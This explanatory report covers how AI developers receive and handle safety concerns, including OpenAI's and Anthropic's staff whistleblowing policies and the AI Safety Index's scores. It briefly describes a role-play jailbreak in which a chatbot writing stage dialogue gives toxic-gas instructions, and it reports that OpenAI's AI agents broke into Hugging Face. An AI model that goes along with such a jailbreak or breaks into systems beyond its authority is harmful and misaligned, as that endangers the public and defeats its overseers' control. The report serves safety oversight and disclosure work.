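# Channels for reporting AI safety concerns: disclosure routes and contact arrangements at AI developers

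## The routes a safety concern can take

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train large AI models and sell access to them as chatbots, coding tools and parts of other firms' products. Sometimes a person notices that a model does something dangerous, or that a company is ignoring its own safety rules, and wants to tell someone who can act on it. That person may be an employee, a university researcher, a home user, a regulator or a journalist. A developer that learns its own system has caused harm may also need to tell a government authority, the affected organisations and the public.

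Developers seldom handle all reports and questions about safety through one channel. Anthropic, for example, lists a form for security vulnerabilities, a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws), an email address for users and separate channels for staff. This division makes some sense for the developer, since answering a journalist and fixing a software fault take different skills. It causes trouble when people report one problem through several channels at once, or when the person who found it cannot tell which channel to use.

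### Terms

A *reporting channel* is a named route (an inbox, form, hotline, portal or officer) by which a concern reaches someone who has to handle it. A *contact point* is the address, form or person that a developer gives to a particular group. A contact point is often also a reporting channel, but not always. For example, any journalist can find a press office's address, but the staff who read the mail there may not have to treat a question as a safety report.

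A *whistleblower* is a person with inside access who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger, either within the organisation or outside it. The term includes an engineer who writes to the compliance officer, though everyday usage tends to keep it for people who go to the newspapers. *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes whistleblowers as the people best able to spot risks. Fear of *retaliation*, meaning any adverse treatment for having raised a concern, often deters them. Most whistleblowers are employees. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020 from public lists, and in these at least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault.

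The terms for what has gone wrong are less settled. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *flaw* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a written or implied policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An *incident* is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, so a model can have a flaw for months without any incident. The paper defines both *hazard* and *vulnerability* as conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second, so the name for a finding can depend on who receives it.

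Definitions of "incident" also differ. *Name it to tame it*, a note on terminology from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, defines an AI incident as an event that has caused actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Anything that could lead to harm but has not yet is a hazard. If a chatbot gives one forbidden answer and nobody acts on it, that is an incident under Longpre and colleagues' wording, because the answer broke a policy, but probably only a hazard under the OECD's. This matters because a duty to report an event depends on how the relevant rule defines the event.

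*Triage* is the first sorting of reports by type, urgency and the team that should handle them. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, splits this work into validation (checking whether a report is accurate) and prioritisation (deciding which reports come first). Validation can be complicated for AI models. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reporting the problem got access to it and where that person was. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

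*Coordinated disclosure* is the practice of telling the affected developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. It comes from software security. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* justifies it on the grounds that a public warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy exists. The guide divides the process into phases: someone discovers and reports the problem, the recipient validates and prioritises the report, the vendor prepares a fix, the public learns of the problem, and whoever runs the product installs the fix. Throughout, each participant keeps asking what to do about the new knowledge and who else needs it. The process ends when nothing more needs to be done and nobody else needs to be told.

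### Who writes to whom

The table shows the usual arrangement. Job titles differ between companies, and at a small developer one person may do most of these jobs.

| Direction | Other party | Usual form of the message | Team that usually handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming | Staff | Word to a manager, internal incident channel, hotline | Safety for a technical fault; compliance or legal for a complaint about conduct |
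| Incoming | Outside researchers | Vulnerability form, bug bounty, safety mailbox | Security, sometimes safety |
| Incoming | Users | Button beside the answer, support form, safety mailbox | User support or safety |
| Incoming | Regulators | Letter or call to a named officer | Legal, with compliance |
| Incoming | Journalists | Email to the press office | Communications |
| Outgoing | Authorities | Incident report | Legal or compliance, with facts from safety and security |
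| Outgoing | Affected organisations | Direct notice | Security, with legal |
| Outgoing | The public | Statement, blog post or technical report | Communications, with legal |

People who raise safety concerns with an AI developer differ a good deal in what they can insist on. A regulator may have the power to demand an answer. A journalist can't demand one but can publish without it. Researchers can also publish, though with less leverage, and a user with a complaint has almost no leverage. Staff know the most, but they are also the only group whose livelihood depends on the developer.

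Reports to authorities have a long history in other industries, where officials use them to find patterns that no single company can see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives American examples. The National Transportation Safety Board receives reports of aircraft incidents, and two health agencies jointly run a register of adverse events after vaccination. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety problems for the aviation regulator, so pilots can describe a mistake without reporting it directly to the regulator. Some AI laws now require incident reports as well.

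### One flaw and four people who notice it

Suppose a developer's chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxic gas when someone asks outright. If the person instead asks for dialogue for a stage play, the chatbot writes the scene and includes working instructions in a character's lines.

An employee who notices a safety problem in a log of test conversations can tell her manager or post the log in the internal channel for such problems. She can reasonably expect a colleague to reply within a day or so and to let her follow the work on a fix. If the team decides to leave the problem alone because a launch is close, her concern is now about that decision rather than the model's behaviour, and it belongs with a compliance officer or a hotline, perhaps anonymously. The response there is less certain. She should receive an acknowledgement and some promise of confidentiality (developers have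 staff policies on this), but she may never learn the outcome.

Evidence from outside AI gives some idea of what people in her position do next. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, cites data from the whistleblower programme of the SEC, the US securities regulator, showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to deal with the matter inside their organisations. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the first reports went to someone outside, and by the last report the share was over 80%. The two figures are hard to reconcile exactly, but both show that many people report internally first. Both cover only cases that ended in an award or public notice, so they leave out people whose employers quietly fixed the problem. Beri and Baker also found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases (the range reflects gaps in the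 records). Famous cases may well overstate that risk, but the employee has no better figure to go by.

A month later, an academic who runs automated tests on the public chatbot finds the same trick. He could use a vulnerability form, a bug bounty or a general safety address, and it is not obvious whether a stage play counts as a security problem. Longpre and colleagues, who surveyed reporting forms across the field, write that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report and that even experienced researchers struggle to choose. If he picks well, he can expect an acknowledgement, technical questions, possibly a payment, and a negotiation over when he may publish. Otherwise, he may be told that the matter is out of scope, or get no reply. CERT/CC treats silence as a routine problem, attributes it mostly to shifting priorities, and advises reporters to keep trying.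 If that fails, an outside coordinator can step in.

He may also need to report the problem to more than one company. Bommasani and colleagues note that a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, often works on other companies' models too. If the stage play also works on a rival's chatbot, the rival needs to know, and the first developer may not pass the report on.

The third person is a user who really is writing a play. The answer alarms him, so he presses the button beside it and gets an automatic thank-you. He should probably not expect more, because his report is one of a great many, he does not know which version of the model he was using, and the safety team may see his report only as part of a weekly count. That is a pity, because his report, unlike the employee's log and the academic's tests, is evidence that the flaw turns up in ordinary use.

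A reader may send screenshots to a journalist, who reproduces the result and asks the developer's press office for comment by five o'clock the next day. The journalist can expect a short statement cleared with the lawyers, a refusal to comment, or no reply. The question will reach an engineer only if someone in the press office thinks to forward it. The article will appear in any case, so the developer loses the time to respond privately that coordinated disclosure would have given it. However, Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that companies often make real improvements once a problem in a released system becomes visible.

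The safety team now has a ticket it has put off, the security team has a submission it may have ruled out of scope, user support has a complaint, and communications has a press query. Each looks minor, but together they show when the company first knew, how reliably the trick works, that ordinary users run into it, and that the public is about to hear of it. Because the messages arrive in separate inboxes, anyone is less likely to notice that all four concern the same flaw unless the people doing triage tell each other what they have received.

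The outgoing routes are needed if a person follows the instructions and ends up in hospital. By any definition, the flaw has then led to an incident. Lawyers work out whether the company must report it to an authority, and the communications team drafts a public statement. Other firms have built products on the same model. One might be a tutoring company, which CERT/CC would call a deployer, whose pupils could get the same answer. The tutoring company may need notice more urgently than anyone else, because it can switch the feature off while the developer is still preparing a fix.

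### When the model is still inside the company

If the developer in the example had not released the model and used it only in-house, only the employee, of the four, could still raise the concern. The user would never encounter the model, the academic could not test it, and no reader would have screenshots to send.

Kwon and Casper make this argument in general terms. People outside a company learn about released systems from users' reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. A system used only in-house produces none of these signals, so outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them. The in-house system may well be the riskier one. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. They may also let a model change experimental code or launch training runs, which no public chatbot can do on the company's own servers.

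*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as relying more and more on highly capable models for their own research and engineering. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), ten of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and four expected a public release. Twenty opinions are weak evidence for a forecast, but the participants gave plausible reasons for companies to keep such models private, such as speeding up their own research.

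Outsiders depend on the companies for information about more than unreleased models. Bommasani and colleagues write that most of what anyone knows about developers' practices comes from the developers' deliberate disclosures, and that employees add to it only in exceptional circumstances. They also say that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify a technology's harms. These claims are consistent because outsiders can find harms in products they can try, but they need someone inside the company to tell them about work they cannot see.

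It is hard to estimate how much insiders would reveal if the channels worked well. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports whistleblowers in the industry, reports that in other industries whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. Colleagues therefore seem to catch a lot that formal checks miss. But fraud is a distant comparison, because it usually breaks a known law and leaves records, whereas an AI researcher may be worried about a danger that has no agreed measure yet.

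Companies sometimes give outsiders access, so employees are not quite the only witnesses. Charnock and colleagues mention a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also found weaknesses in safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had not made public. Kwon and Casper contrast this company-granted access with nuclear power, where the American regulator keeps its own inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

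Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose more about their in-house models, including which channels employees can use to report incidents and how the company responds. They accept that details about safeguards could help competitors or attackers, so they propose summaries for the public and fuller accounts for regulators and trusted third parties.

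## How OpenAI and Anthropic handle reports from their own staff

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the few AI developers that have published rules for staff who want to raise a concern. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers almost any complaint staff could have, while Anthropic's *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy* covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

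Both companies revised their policies in early 2026. OpenAI's revised policy is dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), and the company announced it in a post the same day (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic first published its policy in December 2025, released a revision to staff in February 2026, and posted that revision publicly on 24 March. The RSP has changed several times since, and Anthropic issued version 3.4 on 8 July. Its changelog lists no change to staff reporting after the February rewrite, so the February reporting policy is probably still in force.

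### Two kinds of concern at OpenAI

OpenAI sorts concerns into two kinds. *Misconduct* breaks the law, a regulation or company policy, or endangers health and safety at work. It includes fraud, harassment, leaks to the media and intentional breaches of the company's AI policies. An *AI Safety Concern* is any good-faith concern that a model, product or service could harm customers, third parties or society, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include unsafe answers from a model, gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

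The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. Contractors should normally go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

Someone who wants to report Misconduct can choose whom to tell: a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a round-the-clock reporting service that OpenAI set up in April 2024. The report then goes through these steps:

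1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days.
2. After a check for conflicts of interest, OpenAI passes it to a suitable team. For a credible allegation this is usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. Investigators may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague, and OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of a serious one.
3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy.
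4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
5. OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the matter. Barring extenuating circumstances, it also gives an update within 30 days of the report.
6. After complaints such as retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30–45 days after closing the case.

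The 30-day limit applies to the update, not the investigation. OpenAI could take six months over a difficult case and still meet its target by updating the person who reported it within the first month. The fourth step also leaves unclear who the appropriate manager would be if the complaint concerned a senior executive.

OpenAI prefers that staff first raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion, because it says these questions take a lot of context to judge. It asks people who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, OpenAI writes, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is reasonable up to a point, since researchers at an AI company often argue about risk and Compliance can't open a case for every disagreement. Employees can still go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any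 time.

Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts. They assess whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information, rather than whether the model is safe. If so, they can conclude that this is a business or policy decision and take no further action. They can also escalate the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on safety decisions) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that the process is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells the reporter when the review has ended, and OpenAI warns that some employees will not be fully satisfied with the result.

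Compliance officers are better placed to check how colleagues made a decision than to judge the science behind it, so the review's limited aim is understandable. But a bad decision can pass if the right people made it and had reviewed the right documents. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's assessment of the new version, notes that an employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated way to appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee.

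AIWI lists the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update among the main improvements in OpenAI's new policy, but OpenAI states these deadlines only for Misconduct reports. It gives no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, even though a concern about a launch next week is more urgent than most complaints about expenses.

### Anonymity on the Integrity Line

Staff can report to the Integrity Line anonymously, either verbally or in writing. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. Compliance, which manages the line, can send questions back through it or ask for a meeting, and the reporter can decline. Follow-up helps because investigators often can't do much with a single anonymous note.

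The technology can't hide identifying details in the report itself. If only four people knew about a missing test, an accurate description of it narrows the possible reporters to those four. The reporter can leave out details, but then Compliance has less information.

In the October 2024 version of the policy, OpenAI (2024) also forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters. The 2026 version has no such ban. A manager who tried to do so might still break the rule against retaliation, which covers adverse action intended to discourage people from raising concerns, but someone would have to show that intent. The old rule was simpler, and it is hard to see why OpenAI dropped it.

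When people give their names, OpenAI promises to share information only with those who need to know it. In the European Union, it also promises not to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone except authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. AIWI points out that the second promise appears only in the policy's EU appendix, so staff elsewhere cannot tell whether they have the same protection.

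### What OpenAI changed after 2024

OpenAI published its three-page 2024 policy after a public dispute over its exit agreements. Staff could report to a manager, HR or the Integrity Line, but the policy's general contact address belonged to the legal team. The policy set no deadlines, and OpenAI could decide whether to share the result with people who gave their names.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected to the legal team's role, because the same lawyers would have to defend the company if the complaint turned into a dispute. AIWI had the same worry, citing a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government.

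The 2026 policy is 13 pages long and gives the central role to Compliance. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the previous policy and judged that the new one at least partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear how much they influenced the result. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives.

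The main improvement for safety concerns in OpenAI's current policy is that Compliance tracks them and can escalate them above the team responsible for the subject. In 2024, OpenAI treated objections to product launches as concerns about "business or policy decisions" and referred them to that team, so a researcher who thought a launch was reckless could have her complaint sent to the people who had planned it.

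One change in wording may have weakened OpenAI's policy. In 2024, its examples of misconduct included any violation of company policy on the safe development, testing or use of AI. The equivalent entry in the 2026 list covers breaches of law and *intentional* violations of OpenAI's policies. A careless breach might still count under the general definition of Misconduct, which includes conduct that violates company policy, but an employee who reports one can no longer be sure of an investigation.

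### Anthropic's narrower policy

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the original December version of the policy. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, though AIWI thinks it may also cover research partners and organisations that evaluate the company's models. It deals with suspected breaches of the RSP. Other legal violations and misconduct fall under separate, broader compliance rules, which Anthropic had not then published.

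There is little sign that this has changed. In July 2026 Anthropic listed three main channels through which staff can report AI safety concerns: an emergency response system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for RSP violations. None of these is a general channel for reporting misconduct, so an outsider can't compare how the two companies would treat an employee who reported something such as fraud or harassment.

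According to Anthropic's summary, the February revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible RSP violations. These inquiries do not count as reports. They suit someone who has noticed something odd and isn't sure which rule it breaks. The risk is that an employee believes she has reported a problem and waits for an investigation that nobody has opened.

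Anthropic staff can make formal reports by email or through a hotline. For anonymous reports, Anthropic uses a tool from NAVEX, an outside compliance company. By default, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), investigates reports. Jared Kaplan held this role in December 2025.

Under the RSP, this officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and makes judgment calls on what the policy means. The officer and the chief executive together give final approval to Risk Reports, in which Anthropic sets out the dangers of its models and why it thinks it can go ahead. An employee who believes that a launch broke the RSP would therefore, by default, be complaining to someone who approved it.

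Anthropic commits in the RSP to letting staff bypass the officer by offering more than one recipient for reports, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. When the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is stronger than the December policy, which sent such complaints to Anthropic's president. However, Anthropic has redacted the recipients in the public copy of the reporting policy. Staff presumably know who they are, but outsiders cannot check whether the alternative executive is far enough removed from launch decisions to be useful.

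Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, take corrective action if the report proves correct, and document both the report and the findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

Including unsubstantiated reports in the updates is a useful safeguard, because the officer can't keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it. The safeguard is weaker if the updates give little detail, since a board told only that there were three reports, none upheld, will not know whether to ask more. OpenAI's policy has no equivalent, and AIWI lists the lack of regular reporting to the board among the policy's remaining gaps. The RSP, however, sets no time limit for investigations and does not commit Anthropic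 to telling the reporter the outcome.

### A skipped evaluation under both policies

Suppose an engineer finds that her company has launched a model without an evaluation that she believes the company's safety rules required. The evaluation is on the schedule but has no result, and a colleague tells her that the team ran out of time.

At OpenAI, she would normally start by asking the people who ran the launch. There may be an innocent explanation, such as another team having done the test under a different name. If she isn't satisfied, she can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line. Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is the first item in OpenAI's list of AI Safety Concerns, so her report would probably get a Compliance review, with no deadline and no formal investigation.

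If a manager knowingly ordered the team to drop the test, however, that looks like an intentional violation of an AI policy, which is Misconduct. The engineer should then get an acknowledgement within two business days, an investigator who collects documents and interviews people, and an update within 30 days. The handling of the same missing test therefore depends on the manager's intent, which the engineer is unlikely to know when she reports it. OpenAI does not explain how Compliance would choose between the two processes, or whether a safety review that found evidence of intent would become an investigation. She would do well to describe her report as both a safety concern and possible Misconduct. OpenAI tells staff to report possible Misconduct even if they are unsure that it qualifies.

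In a safety review, she has a reasonably strong case, because Compliance is supposed to check that the decision makers had enough information, and a result was missing. Compliance could escalate her report to the Safety Advisory Group. But if that group had already approved the launch knowing the result was missing, Compliance might decide the right people had made the decision and close the review.

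At Anthropic, the engineer first has to work out whether the RSP required the evaluation, which may be difficult. In the 2024 version of the RSP, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations and asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from dangerous capabilities. Under the current version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for each model the report covers. It also promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Releasing such a model without that analysis would clearly breach the policy, but leaving out one test from an internal checklist might not.

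The right channel may also depend on what the test covered. Anthropic's RSP thresholds currently deal with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Cyber offence comes under the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations. If the team skipped a cyber evaluation, the engineer may have found a breach of the framework rather than the RSP, and the RSP channel may be the wrong place to report it. An informal inquiry would help her in this situation.

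If the RSP did require the test, she can report by email or anonymously through the hotline. The Responsible Scaling Officer may well have approved the launch, so she might prefer to report to the other executive. If her complaint is that the officer knew about the gap and approved the launch anyway, it should also reach a board member. Her report should appear in the next quarterly update to the board whatever the investigation finds, but the RSP does not guarantee that she will hear the result.

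If an Anthropic employee reports a gap, her chances of staying anonymous depend partly on how she found it. Since July, Anthropic has had to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, where it previously had to share them with all staff who have regular clearance. A couple of hundred people could have spotted a gap in one of those reports, but only a handful may have been able to see one in her own team's schedule. The July change also means that fewer people can notice a gap that appears only in the unredacted text, though other staff still receive a version with minimal redactions.

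The table sets out the three processes. The Anthropic column combines its reporting policy with the commitments in the RSP.

| | OpenAI: Misconduct | OpenAI: AI Safety Concern | Anthropic: suspected RSP breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Breaches of law or company policy, and dangers at work | Any good-faith concern that a model, product or service could cause harm | Possible noncompliance with the RSP only |
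| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within 2 business days as a target; update within 30 days | None stated | "Promptly"; no number of days in the RSP |
| Who looks into it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance with subject experts; no formal investigation | Responsible Scaling Officer by default, with other recipients available |
| Anonymity | Integrity Line, with two-way contact | Integrity Line, with two-way contact | Hotline run with NAVEX's tool |
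| Feedback to the reporter | Notice of resolution, and as much about the outcome as privacy and law allow | Notice that the review has ended | No commitment in the RSP |
| Board involvement | Audit Committee, depending on seriousness | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance escalates | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice of substantiated, material risks |

This engineer can raise her concern more easily under OpenAI's policy, because she doesn't have to prove which rule applies before Compliance will look at it. Anthropic commits more firmly to investigating and telling the board, but only if she can show a possible breach of the RSP.

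### AIWI's questions about Anthropic's policy

AIWI published only first impressions of Anthropic's policy, and it was pleased with much of it. It noted that Anthropic had published the policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. It was also encouraged by Anthropic's promise to check compliance through continuing monitoring and internal and external reviews, a promise no other frontier developer had publicly made. AIWI wants companies to publish figures next on how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and the outcomes of the reports. Anthropic had informally given some information about use of its system in an RSP review with METR, but had not committed to publishing it regularly.

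The main criticism was that the policy is partial. AIWI was confused about how it relates to Anthropic's other, unpublished policies. An employee with a mixed complaint, such as a skipped test and a falsified record, would need to know which policy protects her. AIWI also asked about the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that raising RSP concerns internally is protected activity. The basis matters because an employee protected by statute can take the company to court, and her position is much weaker if she has only Anthropic's word. AIWI also wanted to know which research partners and contractors the policy covers.

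Anthropic does not seem to have answered these questions publicly. Its short account of the February revision covers the new channels, the informal inquiries and the alignment with the new RSP, but none of AIWI's three points. AIWI's promised full evaluation of both companies' policies doesn't seem to have appeared either.

### How far the promises against retaliation go

Both companies promise to protect staff who report. OpenAI's broad definition of retaliation covers dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That exception is reasonable, though an employer who wanted to punish someone would probably describe the punishment in those terms.

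AIWI warns that a company policy does not by itself give employees rights they can enforce in court, particularly in the United States, where most technology workers' contracts allow dismissal at will. It advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. AIWI also says that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally.

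The figure is hard to interpret because three-quarters of the SEC's award recipients also reported internally first. The two percentages describe different groups of people. If they described the same group, those who first reported internally would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who did not. The true ratio could be quite different, but people who report internally first probably face more retaliation, because an employer can hardly retaliate against someone it doesn't know has reported.

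A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether a company has kept its promise. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the software company Hugging Face. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

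OpenAI replied that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. They said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in a public letter, but declined to give details, citing the privacy of employment matters.

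The *Raising Concerns Policy* is consistent with both accounts. Under it, OpenAI protects people who take a concern to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, even if they don't tell the company first. METR, which Balesni feared OpenAI would now cut off, is a non-profit evaluator and not such an authority. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as an example of Misconduct. But OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, so it clearly allowed some conversations with them. Neither side's public statements establish whether the researchers went beyond what the company had authorised.

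The case provides little evidence of how well Compliance handles reports, because the dispute is over contact with outsiders, not a complaint made through the Integrity Line. It may still affect whether people use the line. The three researchers wrote that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues, and an employee deciding whether to report a skipped evaluation has no more access to OpenAI's evidence against the researchers than the public does.

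## Staff channels at other developers, and whether staff trust them

Most other AI developers have no public whistleblowing policy, so outsiders have to rely on group-wide codes of conduct, brief statements on company websites and companies' answers to questionnaires. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the fullest collection of this material. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the index in July with evidence up to 3 June.

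The available evidence mostly shows whether the large Western companies have a staff channel, if one takes their word for it. It gives only a rough idea of whether the channels' rules are good on paper, and very little information about whether staff use them.

### What the index measures

The institute assessed nine developers and used three indicators for whistleblowing:

- *Policy transparency* is how much outsiders can read. The tiers run from nothing, through fragments, to the full policy, and the highest level also requires figures on reports, outcomes and staff trust.
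- *Policy quality* is a set of 29 items, each scored from 0 to 10. The institute took most of them from an international standard (ISO 37002), the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines and the EU Whistleblowing Directive, then added items on AI, such as protection for people who report breaches of a company's safety framework.
- *Reporting culture and track record* covers conduct: past cases, leaders' treatment of dissent, leaks, departures over safety, and the use of non-disparagement agreements, which forbid a person to criticise the company.

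Reviewers from a panel of seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade for its governance as a whole, including its legal structure. These grades are often the most visible result, but they do not rate whistleblowing on its own.

In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing. The questions covered whether a policy exists and is public, who oversees it, and whether investigators need management's approval. They also covered what people can report and to whom, whom the policy protects, anonymity, deadlines, and contracts that might deter disclosure. None of the 16 covered how many reports a company had received or what it did about them.

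Five companies returned the survey, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave new answers on whistleblowing. Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai chose "No changes since last year", which let them skip the section. Google DeepMind's latest answers therefore come from the previous round, in winter 2025. Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing questions in that round, so the institute still has no answers from it on the subject. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

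### What each company has disclosed

The table gives the institute's findings for the companies other than OpenAI, which scored 5.4 for policy quality, and Anthropic, which scored 5.7.

| Developer | What outsiders can find | Latest survey answers on whistleblowing | Policy quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, with reporting routes and a no-retaliation clause | Winter 2025 | 5.6 |
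| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy and integrity line; main whistleblower policy unpublished | 2026 | 4.7 |
| xAI | Statement that staff can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety | Winter 2025 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | Statement that it has a policy and an anonymous channel | None | 0.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Group code of ethics, which directs reports to the Compliance Officer | None | 0.5 |
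| Z.ai | Nothing found | Declined | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | None | 0.0 |

Google told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a public whistleblowing policy and linked to its code of conduct, but the institute decided that the code did not count as one. Google added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. In its survey answers, it said that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that people can go to regulators if it misses a deadline. Only Google's staff can check whether the internal policies match these answers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a deadline for finishing an investigation.

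Meta says all its personnel can read its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy. It is also developing rules for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, its safety rules for powerful models. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will eventually go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. As at Anthropic, a complaint about a launch could therefore reach someone who wanted the launch.

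xAI's answers in 2025 described a much thinner policy. It covered breaches of law but not safety concerns more generally, set no deadlines and protected outside disclosure only to a competent regulator. An engineer there who thought a model was dangerous but legal would have had no obvious channel. Mistral describes its anonymous channel as one for "users" to report possible issues or fraud, so it is not even clear that the channel is meant for staff.

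The Future of Life Institute found no published policy from DeepSeek or Z.ai, but either company could have an internal channel. The institute cautions against reading too much into the lack of voluntary commitments from Chinese companies, which tend to respond to draft laws and government standards instead. Its reviewers disagreed about how to treat such cases. Some saw little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies.

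### How far to trust the quality scores

The institute gave 0 for any item on which it had no information, so a low score can mean that a policy is bad or just that it is private. The zeros for DeepSeek and Z.ai are due entirely to missing information.

The differences at the top of the table are too small to support a ranking. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous reporting with two-way contact, although its published policy describes this. Full marks on this item would raise its overall score to about 5.6, level with Google. Google got 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it had told the institute that it does so. Meta got full marks for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework, even though it was still developing the rules for such reports. Mistral's overall score of 0.5 also seems to be an arithmetic error, since its marks on the individual items work out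 at about 0.1.

The scores are more useful for separating companies that have described a substantial system from those that have not. But much of the evidence on Google and Meta comes from the companies themselves, and the institute says it cannot verify their claims. AIWI, which supported the institute's research on policy quality, cites a comparison of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that put Google in the bottom three. That ranking is hard to reconcile with Google's score, which is close to the best in the AI industry, though the comparison may have used different criteria or documents.

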